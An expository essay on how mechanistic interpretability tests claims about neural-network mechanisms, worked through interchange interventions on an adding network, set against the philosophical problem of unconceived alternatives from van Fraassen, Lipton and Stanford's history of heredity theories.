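# Unconceived alternatives and the completeness of hypothesis spaces in mechanistic interpretability

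## How do researchers test a claim about a network's mechanism, and what can the test leave out?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Engineers write a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. The resulting procedure is not written anywhere in a form a person can read, so researchers try to recover it. They propose a description of what happens inside the network, usually a short algorithm, and test that description by changing the network's internal state and observing the effect on the output.

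A check of this kind can only score a description that somebody has proposed. Philosophers of science call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. When researchers accept an explanation, another that nobody has formulated yet may fit the evidence at least as well. The problem matters in practice because people want to use explanations to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and to predict how they will act in situations nobody has tried. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists both among the field's goals.

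### Activations, circuits and maps

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, using weights that are set in training and stay the same for every input. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with the input. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers, and each layer outputs 768 activations for every token (a word, a number or a fragment of one).

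An experimenter can read and overwrite any activation in a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast this with brains, economies and the weather, where nobody can measure or manipulate the small parts so precisely. Researchers have the network's complete arithmetic, but a human reader can learn almost nothing from it, so missing data is not the main obstacle.

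A candidate algorithm is a simple step-by-step computation proposed as a description of what the network does internally. To test it, researchers need an alignment map, which specifies which internal states of the network stand for which variable of the algorithm. In the simplest case, the map assigns a variable to a particular group of neurons. Researchers now more often assign it to a linear subspace, a flat slice through the space of activations that may involve every neuron in a layer a little. Distributed alignment search finds this slice by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network's behaviour under intervention agrees with the candidate algorithm as closely as possible, so the map is fitted to the hypothesis under test.

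A circuit is a subset of a network's units, with the connections between them, that contains at least one path from input to output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe the usual standard for a good circuit, which is that it should give the same answers as the whole network when run alone. They hold that a full explanation must supply both the algorithm (the "what") and its place in the network (the "where").

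### One interchange intervention, worked through

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced their version of the test with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A person might add *a* and *b* first and then add *c*. The hypothesis is that the network does the same, with the activations at some location L encoding *a*+*b* and later layers adding *c* to that value.

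The experimenter picks two inputs, a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 5, 6), then runs the network on the source and records the activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, these activations encode 4+5 = 9. Next, the experimenter runs the network on the base, which normally produces 6. When the computation reaches L, the experimenter replaces the activations there, which should encode 1+2 = 3, with the recorded ones and changes nothing else. Under the candidate algorithm, the output should now be 9+3 = 12.

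This is an interchange intervention. The trial succeeds if the network outputs 12. An output of 6 would suggest that L plays no part in the sum, and an output of 15 would suggest that L already holds the source's whole total.

One success is weak evidence, and this pair of inputs happens to show why. Suppose L really held *b*+*c*. The swap would then give 1+5+6, which is also 12. If L held *a*+*c*, it would give 4+2+6, which is 12 again. Each source number exceeds its counterpart in the base by 3, so bringing in any two of them raises the total by 6. A source of (4, 3, 9) separates the algorithms:

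| Base | Source | L holds *a*+*b* | L holds *b*+*c* | L holds *a*+*c* | L holds *a*+*b*+*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 3, 9) | 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 |

Experimenters therefore repeat the swap over many pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs on which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts) ÷ (all pairs tried)

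With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and 1,000,000 ordered pairs of base and source. Most tasks have too many pairs to test them all, so researchers test a sample. If the network gives the predicted answer on 870 of 1,000 sampled pairs, the IIA is 0.87. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score on these pairs is the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

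Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this experiment on a real model. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, then tested seven candidates at each layer. In three candidates a state held one of the numbers, in three it held the sum of two, and in one it held the sum of all three. The test found the single numbers up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, the candidates with partial sums were only partly accurate. The sum of the first two numbers, *a* + *b*, did better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second.

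The candidate with the whole sum scored perfectly at every layer because it specifies almost nothing about the mechanism, only that the network computes the answer and then outputs it. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model, and it shows that an explanation can have a high IIA without being informative. They also find intermediate scores hard to interpret. If 70% of the swaps succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading account of a network that does something else.

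### Two routes to an explanation

In the adding example, the researcher started with an algorithm and then searched the network for it. Many studies instead locate components first and then work out what they do. Méloux and colleagues call these two routes "what-then-where" and "where-then-what", and Sharkey and colleagues draw a similar line between finding components for given roles and finding roles for given components. Either way, the researcher settles much of what the study can conclude before running the first intervention. A study's hypothesis space is the set of explanations it could have returned, and the two routes fix it differently.

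In the circuit-first approach, the researcher breaks the network into parts, finds the parts that matter for some behaviour, describes what each one does and tests the descriptions. The researcher doesn't list the possible answers in advance, but the choice of units and vocabulary limits what those answers can be. The units might be single neurons, attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text) or whole layers, and a mechanism that cuts across the chosen units will be hard to see. In experiments on tiny networks, Méloux and colleagues read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR, so they could not find a gate spread over two neurons, a limitation they acknowledge.

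Software now does much of the work of finding circuits. Describing what their parts do is still largely manual, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can do this step. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and revises the proposal if the test contradicts it. Khan and colleagues scored the agent on 84 small networks with known circuits, using five labels for a component's role: mapper, aggregator, combiner, router and indicator. The best of four language models chose the right label 79% of the time. The agent saw the labels only after it had settled on a description in its own words, because Khan and colleagues expected that showing them earlier would limit its reasoning to those labels. This removes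 one restriction on how the agent can describe a component, but the agent still takes the circuit's components as given.

Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model that wasn't built to have a known mechanism. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 components. The researchers acknowledge that an agent may partly be recalling what it has read about circuits like this, which others have already analysed.

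The hypothesis space is easier to inspect on the algorithm-first route because researchers write it out. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, a price and two amounts, and asked it to answer yes if the price lay between the amounts and no otherwise. They listed four algorithms that would solve this task.

| Candidate algorithm | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random map |
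|---|---|---|
| Check the price against the lower limit, then bring in the upper one | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Check both limits separately, then combine the answers | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Measure the distance from the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Carry the whole range forward as one unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca got 85% of the answers right. The baseline in the last column matters because the output is always yes or no, so a meaningless alignment map will often produce the predicted answer by luck. Compared with that baseline, the first two candidates look good and the other two look poor. The first two are compatible, since the first describes half of what the second describes in full. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the boundaries, and the alignment held up when they changed the price range, added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no". These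 results are decent evidence that the boundary checks are real, but much weaker evidence that no fifth algorithm would have done better.

Méloux and colleagues observed in 2025 that no systematic method exists for choosing candidate algorithms. Researchers had proposed a few by hand, out of a vast number of possibilities. People tend to list the procedures they would follow themselves, which works for adding numbers but is not much help with tasks like predicting how a protein folds.

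*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) still describes expert proposals as the normal practice, but it offers a way to learn a candidate directly from the activations. The researchers trained five small networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, then used their method to look for three underlying factors. One factor tracked divisibility by 2 closely, with a correlation of 0.80. The match to divisibility by 3 was much looser, at 0.32 on a measure that also picks up non-linear relations. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the method failed or the networks use some other trick that works only for numbers up to a million. The method also needs to know the number of factors in advance, and it assumes that a few factors carry all the influence among the neurons. Researchers using it don't have to list candidate algorithms, but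 these assumptions limit the hypothesis space.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that both proposes hypotheses and runs the experiments. The agent that proposes hypotheses draws on two databases, one of earlier findings about mechanisms and one that spans several disciplines. This could produce much longer and more varied lists of hypotheses than a single research group would write. It is less clear whether the agent can reach explanations with no precedent in either database.

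### Tested, expressible, possible

The hypotheses that a study tests are a subset of those its method could express, including any that nobody wrote down. The expressible hypotheses are in turn a subset of all the explanations that might be true of the network.

A study of the adding network might test only "*a*+*b*, then *c*". The same method could also have tested "*b*+*c*, then *a*" and any number of other algorithms. Pîslar and colleagues point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because one can always add useless steps. There are also mechanisms that the method cannot express. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both gaps in their own work. They search for variables only in linear subspaces, so they might miss one that the network stores in a highly non-linear way. They were also "limited by the space of causal models we think to test ourselves".

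When researchers start with an algorithm, the hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses they test, with each algorithm paired with the alignment maps the search can reach. When they start with a circuit, it is closer to the set of hypotheses they can express. In both cases, the hypothesis space can fail in two ways.

Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations inside the hypothesis space fit the evidence equally well. A study that lists both "*a*+*b* first" and "*b*+*c* first" but tries only the source (4, 5, 6) has this problem, because both predict 12. It also happens under much more thorough testing. Méloux and colleagues found a small network in which two different algorithms for the same logical function both reached an IIA of 1.

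A hypothesis space is incomplete when it doesn't contain the best explanation. For example, a study's hypothesis space is incomplete if the network adds *b* and *c* first but the study lists only the other two orders. The GPT-2 experiment is probably a real case. Of the seven candidates, only the trivial one fitted the middle layers well, so Pîslar and colleagues built new candidates that apply one algorithm to some inputs and another to the rest. At layer 7, these explained more inputs non-trivially than any single algorithm had at the same high IIA. Some of that gain comes from flexibility, since the procedure assigns inputs to whichever algorithm already fits them. Still, the original list included no candidate that uses different algorithms for different inputs.

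A study's list of explanations may omit one that another team published years before, which the researchers could fix by reading more widely. The problem is harder when the missing explanation is an unconceived alternative, meaning one that nobody has formulated.

Researchers can break a tie between stated hypotheses with a more discriminating experiment, or with a further criterion such as simplicity. If a hypothesis is missing, someone has to think of it first, and the scores may not show that anything is missing. Suppose the network adds *b* and *c* first, but researchers list only "*a*+*b* first", and every pair they try has the pattern of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). The IIA is then a perfect 1, as it would be if the explanation were correct and had no rivals. Once someone proposes "*b*+*c* first", the two hypotheses fit the results equally well, and a single trial with (4, 3, 9) distinguishes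 them.

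## What is the problem of unconceived alternatives in the philosophy of science?

Philosophers came to this problem by asking when it is reasonable to believe a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. This way of reasoning is called inference to the best explanation. Doctors use it to diagnose patients, mechanics to find faults, and scientists to infer things nobody can see, such as atoms, from what they can observe. Scientific realists, who hold that our best theories are at least approximately true even about unobservable things, rely on it heavily.

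### The best of a bad lot

Suppose you hear scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and your cheese disappears. You think of three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank on you, you are hallucinating and losing your memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but you would be unwise to believe it, because you haven't considered that there might be a mouse. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts this example from Bas van Fraassen, whose *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) contains the classic statement of the problem.

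Van Fraassen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Inference to the best explanation picks the best of the hypotheses that people have actually proposed.
2. To believe a hypothesis is, at the least, to consider it more likely to be true than not.
3. The best hypothesis in a set can be more likely true than not only if the truth is more likely than not to be in the set.
4. Comparing the hypotheses in the set with one another gives no reason to think that the truth is among them.
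5. So the fact that a hypothesis is the best in the set does not justify believing it.

The third step is arithmetic. Let *q* be the probability that the true explanation is in the set, and let *r* be the probability that you rank it first if it is there. Your top-ranked explanation is then true with probability *q* × *r*, which cannot exceed *q*. Even if you are an excellent judge and *r* is 0.95, a *q* of 0.5 gives your top-ranked explanation a probability of only 0.475, so it is slightly more likely to be false than true. Comparing the explanations more carefully can raise *r* but does not change *q*. Some philosophers try to estimate the probability that the truth lies outside the set, either by reserving probability for a catch-all (the hypothesis that none of the stated ones is true) or by treating a long failure to find rivals as evidence that few exist (the no-alternatives argument).

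Van Fraassen also argued that *q* is low. Many theories that nobody has formulated would probably explain the evidence as well as our best one does. They disagree with each other about what lies beyond that evidence, so most of them are false. If we know nothing that sets our theory apart from the others, we should treat it as a random draw from a class of mostly false theories. A realist will object that scientists don't choose theories at random. But the realist then has to explain why human beings should be good at thinking of true theories, and van Fraassen saw little reason to suppose that they are.

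### Good judges with a poor list

In *Is the Best Good Enough?*, Lipton (1993) called this the argument from underconsideration and reduced it to two premises. The ranking premise is that scientists are very good at comparing the theories they have, so if the true theory is among them, they will probably rank it first. The no-privilege premise is that scientists have no reason to think their way of generating theories is likely to produce the true one. A scientist in this position is like someone who bets on Jones to win the Olympics knowing only that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain.

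The ranking premise makes the argument much more than a general doubt about whether we can learn from experience. Lipton thought the premise granted scientists more skill than any sensible realist would claim for them, yet the sceptical conclusion still seemed to follow. The conclusion would also cause practical problems. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than any other drug.

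Lipton distinguished underconsideration from the better-known problem of underdetermination, in which any theory has rivals that the same evidence supports equally well. Underconsideration is a problem of incompleteness. It would disappear if scientists knew every competing theory, because the true one would be on their list and they would rank it first. Underdetermination in this strong form is a problem of non-identifiability, because some theories would still tie even if scientists had every competitor and all possible data.

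The argument doesn't depend on special suspicion of unobservable things. Van Fraassen holds that science should aim only for theories that are right about everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet. Lipton pointed out that scientists have no better guarantee of having thought of such a theory than of having thought of a true one. If the argument works, it also counts against van Fraassen's own view of science.

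### Defending the inference as it stands

Lipton set out the argument in order to refute it. He first tried reducing the candidates to two, a theory and its negation. One of them must be true, so scientists who rank theories reliably can find out which without knowing any other rivals.

Dellsén answers with the example of a burglary. You come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. The hypothesis that someone broke in explains all of this, while its negation, that nobody broke in, explains nothing. If you choose the one that explains more, the break-in wins automatically, as would any other hypothesis that offered an explanation when compared with its own negation. In the case of the missing cheese, the same rule would favor the prank over "there was no prank".

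Lipton anticipated an objection to ranking a theory directly against its negation, and he offered an indirect method. If a more specific version of the theory ranks above the negation, then so does the theory, because the specific version entails it. Dellsén replies that comparing "someone broke in at three o'clock" with "nobody broke in" is no easier than the original comparison. Lipton's method can also show that a theory is probably false, by finding a rival that ranks above it. But nobody was proposing to believe a theory that already ranked below a rival, and the same doubt now applies to the rival.

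Lipton's other, more interesting argument is that anyone who accepts the ranking premise has to give up the no-privilege premise. Scientists judge new theories with the help of theories they already accept, which they use to understand their instruments, describe their data and decide which hypotheses are plausible to begin with. If these background theories were badly wrong, scientists would rank false theories too high and true ones too low, so reliable rankers must have largely true background theories. But those theories won earlier rankings, and true theories could not have won regularly unless scientists had regularly thought of them.

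Dellsén replies that Lipton uses "reliable ranker" in two senses. In the first sense, a reliable ranker orders theories by how well the total evidence supports them. This is all that van Fraassen needs to grant, and it is compatible with a false background because evidence can mislead. In the second sense, a reliable ranker orders theories by how close they are to the truth. This does require a largely true background, but no scientist can do it at will. When Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift, the evidence favoured fixed continents, and it did not favour drift until the 1950s or 1960s. Geologists who preferred fixed continents before then ranked the theories correctly by the evidence, even though the theory they preferred was further from the truth.

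One of Lipton's examples shows the ambiguity. He imagined two scientific communities with equally good methods, one of which happened to think of true theories in the past while the other thought only of wildly false ones. He took it as obvious that they are not now equally reliable. He is right in terms of truth, but the two may be equally reliable in terms of evidence, and members of the unlucky community would have no way of telling which one they belonged to.

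Even if Lipton's argument succeeded, it would give only limited reassurance about any particular theory. Lipton accepted that scientists sometimes fail to generate an approximately right answer, and denied only that they could always fail while remaining good judges. Scientists could therefore have a good record on average and still lack an approximately right answer on their present list.

Jonah Schupbach offered a different defense of inference to the best explanation, arguing that van Fraassen faults it for not doing something it was never meant to do. Modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", can yield false conclusions when its premises are false, but nobody considers that a flaw in the rule. Schupbach thinks a list of candidate explanations that omits the true one is a bad input in the same way as a false premise.

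The comparison fails in the case of the cheese. You did hear scratching, and the prank is the best of the three explanations you considered, so every premise of your inference is true, yet the conclusion is improbable. As Dellsén points out, this can never happen with modus ponens. Schupbach could reply that we should judge the inference on the assumption that the list contains the truth, but Dellsén shows that this assumption would also excuse terrible reasoning. Suppose a source has proposed ten hypotheses and experiments have refuted nine. If we assume that one of the ten is true, we should believe the tenth, even though the source's nine failures are a reason to distrust the source.

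Schupbach (2023), in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, still holds that philosophers weakened the inference too quickly, but allows that the objection may count against particular inferences even if it does not discredit the general form. For anyone deciding whether to believe a particular theory, this concedes most of van Fraassen's point.

### Changing the inference

Dellsén concludes that defenders of inference to the best explanation should revise it. One popular revision requires the best explanation to also be good enough, though nobody has explained in detail what "good enough" means. Dellsén prefers to weaken the conclusion, so that investigators adopt the best available explanation as a working hypothesis for further research rather than believe it. This avoids the problem, since an investigator can hardly do better than to work from the best idea available, but it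 leaves open whether the theory is true.

Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, tries to keep belief as the conclusion by strengthening the premises. Some bad lots come from carelessness. For example, you find a mess in the kitchen and, because you are angry with one of your two roommates, don't consider that the other might have made it. Davey deals with such cases by requiring a hypothesis to be the best of all the *easily available* explanations, including those you would have thought of after calming down or could have learned by asking an expert.

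Other bad lots can arise however careful the investigators are. By 1819, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory explained the behaviour of light better than any available rival, but many physicists declined to believe it for years. David Brewster, for example, doubted that it could account for how various substances, including potassium and gold, interacted with light. Davey adds an invented case in which explorers search a little-known forest for Bigfoot and find nothing. The best explanation may be that there is no Bigfoot, but if the forest keeps surprising the explorers and even the experts know little about its wildlife, the explorers can't be confident that this will still look like the best explanation when they know more.

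Davey therefore proposes that a person is justified in believing a hypothesis H when that person is justified in believing two things:

- H is the best of all the easily available explanations.
- H would remain the best if scientific inquiry freely continued.

The second condition covers explanations that nobody has thought of yet, since further inquiry might reveal them. It excludes the kitchen, Fresnel and Bigfoot cases, as Davey intended. But it also requires a person to have good reason to believe that no better explanation will turn up, which is very close to what van Fraassen said we lack. Davey admits a related worry that evidence strong enough to meet the second condition might already justify belief in H directly, which would make the inference to the best explanation unnecessary.

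Meeting the condition depends on whether a test can count against rivals that nobody has described. Davey says it can, borrowing an argument from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A detective who learns that the killer was under six feet tall can rule out every taller person without listing them. Jean Perrin reasoned similarly about Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. He argued that any cause outside the liquid would make the particles move in a coordinated pattern. He observed only uncoordinated motion, so he could reject all external causes together.

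This does answer van Fraassen, but only when the unknown alternatives share a consequence, as the unknown causes Perrin dismissed did. The ways there might *not* have been a break-in share no such consequence, which is why Dellsén was right that the bare negation of a hypothesis is so hard to test. Perrin's argument also removed only the external causes, leaving open any number of hypotheses about what was happening inside the liquid.

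### What Darwin did not think of

So far the mouse and the kitchen have been made-up cases, and one might ask how often this actually happens in science. P. Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), argued from the historical record that it happens all the time. Philosophers already had an argument called the pessimistic induction, which says that many successful theories of the past turned out to be false and that ours probably will too. Stanford shifted attention from the theories to the people who thought of them. His "new induction", which Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, quotes and discusses, goes roughly like this:

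1. Scientists in the past repeatedly accepted a theory without conceiving of others that the evidence of the time supported about equally well.
2. Later scientists conceived of those alternatives and accepted them, so they were serious theories and not philosophers' inventions.
3. Present scientists are probably in the same position.
4. We should therefore not believe a present theory whose support comes from eliminating its rivals.

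The last step is limited, because the new induction does not apply to a theory that has some other kind of support. Ruhmkorff explains that Stanford describes "recurrent, transient" underdetermination. For a while, the evidence supports today's theory and an alternative equally well, but nobody notices because nobody has thought of the alternative. New evidence may eventually separate the two, but by then there will probably be further alternatives that nobody has thought of.

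Stanford's main cases are three nineteenth-century theories of heredity, by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. Darwin called his theory, published in 1868, pangenesis. According to Cambridge University Library's *The genesis of pangenesis*, he proposed that the parts of an organism shed minute granules called gemmules, which spread through its body and pass its characteristics to its offspring. On this theory, the parent's body makes the material from which the offspring grows, so a child has its mother's nose because her nose contributed gemmules.

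In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford argues that Darwin missed the possibility of a common cause. Parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same stock of hereditary material, passed down the family line. The parent's body would then be a product of that stock, like the child's, and not the source of the child's features. We would expect family resemblance whether the child's features came from the parent's body or from the shared stock.

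Darwin's cousin Galton came to the alternative after trying to confirm Darwin's theory. In December 1869 he wrote to Darwin asking for help finding rabbits of "marked and assured breeds" (letter reprinted in Pearson 1924). He then transfused blood between rabbits to find out whether gemmules travelled in it. The experiments failed, and Galton gave up the idea that the particles circulate in the blood. In *A Theory of Heredity*, he still assumed, as Darwin had, that the body consists of a great many "organic units", but he now supposed that a fertilised egg contains a large number of hereditary elements, which together he called the stirp. A few of these elements develop into the cells of the body, and the rest stay latent and can pass to the next generation.

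Galton had come to see a "fallacy" in "reckoning inheritance in the usual way, from parents to offspring", but he did not break with Darwin completely. Pearson, in *Life of Francis Galton*, thought that Darwin's authority kept Galton from abandoning the gemmules altogether. Galton also continued to believe that organisms could inherit some characteristics that their parents had acquired during life.

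The missing alternative mattered because the two accounts predict different results when something changes a parent's body. The change can reach the offspring if the body supplies the hereditary material, but it will normally end with the parent if parent and child merely share a stock of that material. Darwin's readers could have known every fact about family resemblance in his book and still had no reason to ask which account was true, because they had thought of only one.

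### How much does the history prove?

Three theories from one field in one half-century are a small sample for a conclusion about science in general. Mizrahi objected that the usual list of refuted theories behind the pessimistic induction is not a random sample, since its compiler chose the theories to make a case against realism. Mizrahi's later paper, *Historical Inductions*, accuses Stanford of the same cherry-picking. The objection is fair against any claim about how often scientists miss a serious alternative, because nobody has counted how often this happened in a random sample of accepted theories.

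Pangenesis is also an awkward example of an accepted theory, because Darwin himself called it a "provisional hypothesis". The episode shows that a very able scientist who had thought hard about heredity could overlook a simple alternative. It is weaker evidence that scientists overlook alternatives to theories that have passed many demanding tests.

A different objection concerns what counts as an alternative. Stanford does not want to include every logical possibility, such as Mizrahi's example that the universe's expansion is speeding up because God is blowing on the galaxies, which no available evidence supports. The evidence of the time must have supported the missing theory as well as it supported the accepted one. But this is hard to establish for a theory that nobody had written down, and Stanford grants that in the heredity cases there was no available evidence about the parts that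 people had failed to conceive. The accepted theory and its missing rival were equally supported partly because neither had much support on the point where they differed. If so, the cases are mostly evidence about fields where experimenters do not yet have experimental access to what they are theorising about.

Realists have also suggested that modern science is better organised and less likely to overlook alternatives. Stanford has since argued the opposite, because the structure of modern scientific communities discourages unorthodox theories. Having more scientists makes it more likely that someone will think of an alternative, but not if they all have reason to work on the same ideas.

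Mizrahi's most ambitious reply applies Stanford's induction to philosophy. Past philosophers repeatedly failed to think of serious objections to their favourite theories, so by Stanford's reasoning we should not believe present philosophical theories, including the rejection of scientific realism. This may be a problem for antirealists, but it does little to support realism, which is also a philosophical theory. It also gives no reason to think that Darwin's list was complete.

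### What survives when a theory changes

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, thinks that realists should accept that scientists usually fail to conceive of the theories that will replace their own. If some parts of a theory can be expected to survive its replacement, a realist may believe those parts now and withhold judgment on the rest.

Stanford had two complaints about this strategy. Realists who keep only fragments of their theories may be left with a position not worth defending. They also tend to identify the reliable fragments by looking back at what survived, which doesn't help someone who has to decide today. Chakravartty answers that we can apply at least one test in advance, which is whether scientists know enough about something to manipulate it in highly systematic ways. He also thinks we should believe in properties rather than whole entities. J. J.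 Thomson, Robert Millikan, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all of them believed in negative charge, and experimenters could manipulate it.

Fresnel's theory of light fits this pattern too. In his theory, light waves travelled through an ether, an idea physicists later abandoned. But some of his equations reappeared in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. These equations relate the intensities of the light that strikes, reflects off and passes through a boundary between two materials. Chakravartty thinks they survived because experimenters could use them to control light.

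By this standard, the heredity theories were never good candidates for belief, since nobody could do anything with a gemmule. This is a strong objection to Stanford's choice of cases, but the positive part of the argument is less secure. We already know that charge and Fresnel's equations survived, so they can illustrate the test but don't show how often it would have given the right answer beforehand. Chakravartty admits that the account is only a sketch and describes some of it as hand waving.

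### Causes and laws

In *Causal Realism in the Context of Bell-type Experiments*, Egg (2013) explains more carefully why causal knowledge should be safer than theory. He begins with the simplest objection to inferring an explanation from its success. If *x* explains *y*, and *y* is true, it doesn't follow that *x* is true. Egg thinks causal explanations can meet this objection because anyone who says that *x* caused *y* is already saying that, at least in some cases, *y* would not have happened without *x*. If that claim is right, then *x* really occurred.

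Particle physicists show how one might support such a claim. To find out whether a process occurs, they calculate what signal it would produce in their detector and then look for that signal. Detecting it is not enough, because other processes, called the background, can produce the same signal. They have a case only if they detect more signals than the background can account for. They can then conclude that some of the signals came from the process they were looking for, even if they cannot tell which ones.

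By contrast, when scientists explain a phenomenon with a law, they derive it from the law and some facts about the starting conditions. This makes the law part of a *sufficient* condition for the phenomenon. To infer that the law is true, they would also need to know that the phenomenon would not occur if the law were false, which the derivation does not show. For example, Boyle's law implies that the pressure of a gas will rise if we compress it at a constant temperature, but it does not imply anything about how gases would behave if the law were false. Another law, perhaps one that nobody has formulated, might lead to the same observations.

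This is why Egg considers causal realism a promising answer to Stanford. If a new theory replaces a fundamental law, it can take over all of the old law's successes, leaving no reason to believe the old law. A well-established cause is harder to discard, because any later theory will have to account for the fact that something produced the surplus signals. In the terms of this debate, the cause has causal warrant, while the law has only theoretical warrant.

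Egg's account sets several conditions for causal warrant:

- The claim must be about a concrete thing or event that brings something about. A fundamental law does not qualify, although Egg accepts laws that merely describe regularities found in experiments.
- Some part of the observed effect must be left over after other possible sources have been allowed for, so that at least some of it would not have occurred without the proposed cause.
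- To go further and say exactly how the cause and the effect are connected, scientists generally need to be able to manipulate the cause.

Egg uses the example of two television sets tuned to the same channel to explain why manipulation is needed. Their pictures always match, so someone who only watches them might think one screen controls the other. If changing the picture on one screen makes no difference to the other, it is much more likely that both receive the same broadcast.

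Some quantum physics experiments show what happens when manipulation is not possible. Measurements on pairs of particles that were once together remain correlated over several kilometres, in a way that no influence travelling at or below the speed of light could explain. Egg accepts the philosopher Tim Maudlin's argument that there must be some faster-than-light causal influence. But the experiments do not settle whether one measurement affects the other directly or both depend on a single quantum structure spanning the distance between them. Egg suggests that realists should be more confident that there is some influence than in any particular account of it.

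The argument is weakest in its treatment of the background. Physicists can subtract only the sources they know about or can rule out as a class, so the surplus would include the contribution of any unknown source as well as that of the process they hoped to find. Causal warrant therefore reduces the problem of unconceived alternatives but does not remove it. This warrant is most secure when the conclusion is modest and an experimenter can, as Perrin did, exclude a whole group of causes by testing a consequence they share.

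Darwin and Galton were in the position of someone watching the two televisions. Parent and child match, and Darwin took the parent's body to be the source of the child's. An experimenter who altered the parents' bodies and found the offspring unchanged would have good evidence against Darwin's view even before anyone had proposed a common stock, though the result would not supply that idea. If the offspring had changed, the experimenter could conclude that the parent's body makes a difference to the child, but not that gemmules were responsible.

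## Why can incompatible explanations all pass the same causal tests?

Several incompatible explanations of the same network can pass every test that researchers normally apply. This is true even though researchers can manipulate a network's activations at will, whereas Darwin could not even see the gemmules he proposed. In very small networks, researchers can count the explanations that pass.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

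Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a computer to go through every candidate explanation. One network learned exclusive-or, a logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" holds.

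On the algorithm-first route, the researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for every way to match their variables to parts of the network. They found 159 mappings that had perfect IIA and were minimal, meaning they used no more of the network than they needed. On the circuit-first route, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

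These totals mix disagreements about what the network computes with disagreements about where it does so. The 159 mappings cover only two algorithms, so most of them place the same algorithm on different neurons. That leaves two possible answers to how the network solves the problem, but many more to which neurons to edit. The 85 circuits also differ in location. The interpretations of any one circuit agree about location but give its neurons different roles.

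Some differences of that last sort may be shallow. A neuron's activations don't determine whether a high value means "true" or "false", so one person can read a neuron as AND and another as NAND (the opposite of AND), if they adjust their readings of later neurons to match. The tie between the two algorithms is harder to dismiss. It is also hard to attribute to a small sample, because exclusive-or has four possible inputs and so only 16 ordered pairs of base and source.

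The median counts grew with the size of the network, so the problem does not seem limited to the smallest ones. A test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task closer to practical use, supported the same conclusion.

### When the alignment map does the work

In the exclusive-or study the candidates were simple and the network was tiny. A different kind of tie arises from the alignment map, and it affects networks of any size. Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map may be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task will then pass as a description of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

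- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations will produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
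- The network gets every answer right.

The adding network shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose the network adds *a* and *b* first, but someone claims that it adds *b* and *c* first. Every input produces its own pattern of activations, so a flexible enough map can translate the pattern for (1, 2, 3) into a code with *b*+*c* = 5 in one slot and the remaining details of the input in the others. It can do the same for the source input (4, 3, 9), with 12 in the first slot. The experimenter then replaces the 5 with the 12. No ordinary input would produce the resulting code, which combines 12 with the remaining details of (1, 2, 3), so the map can translate it back into activations that make the network output 1 + 12 = 13, as the false hypothesis predicts.

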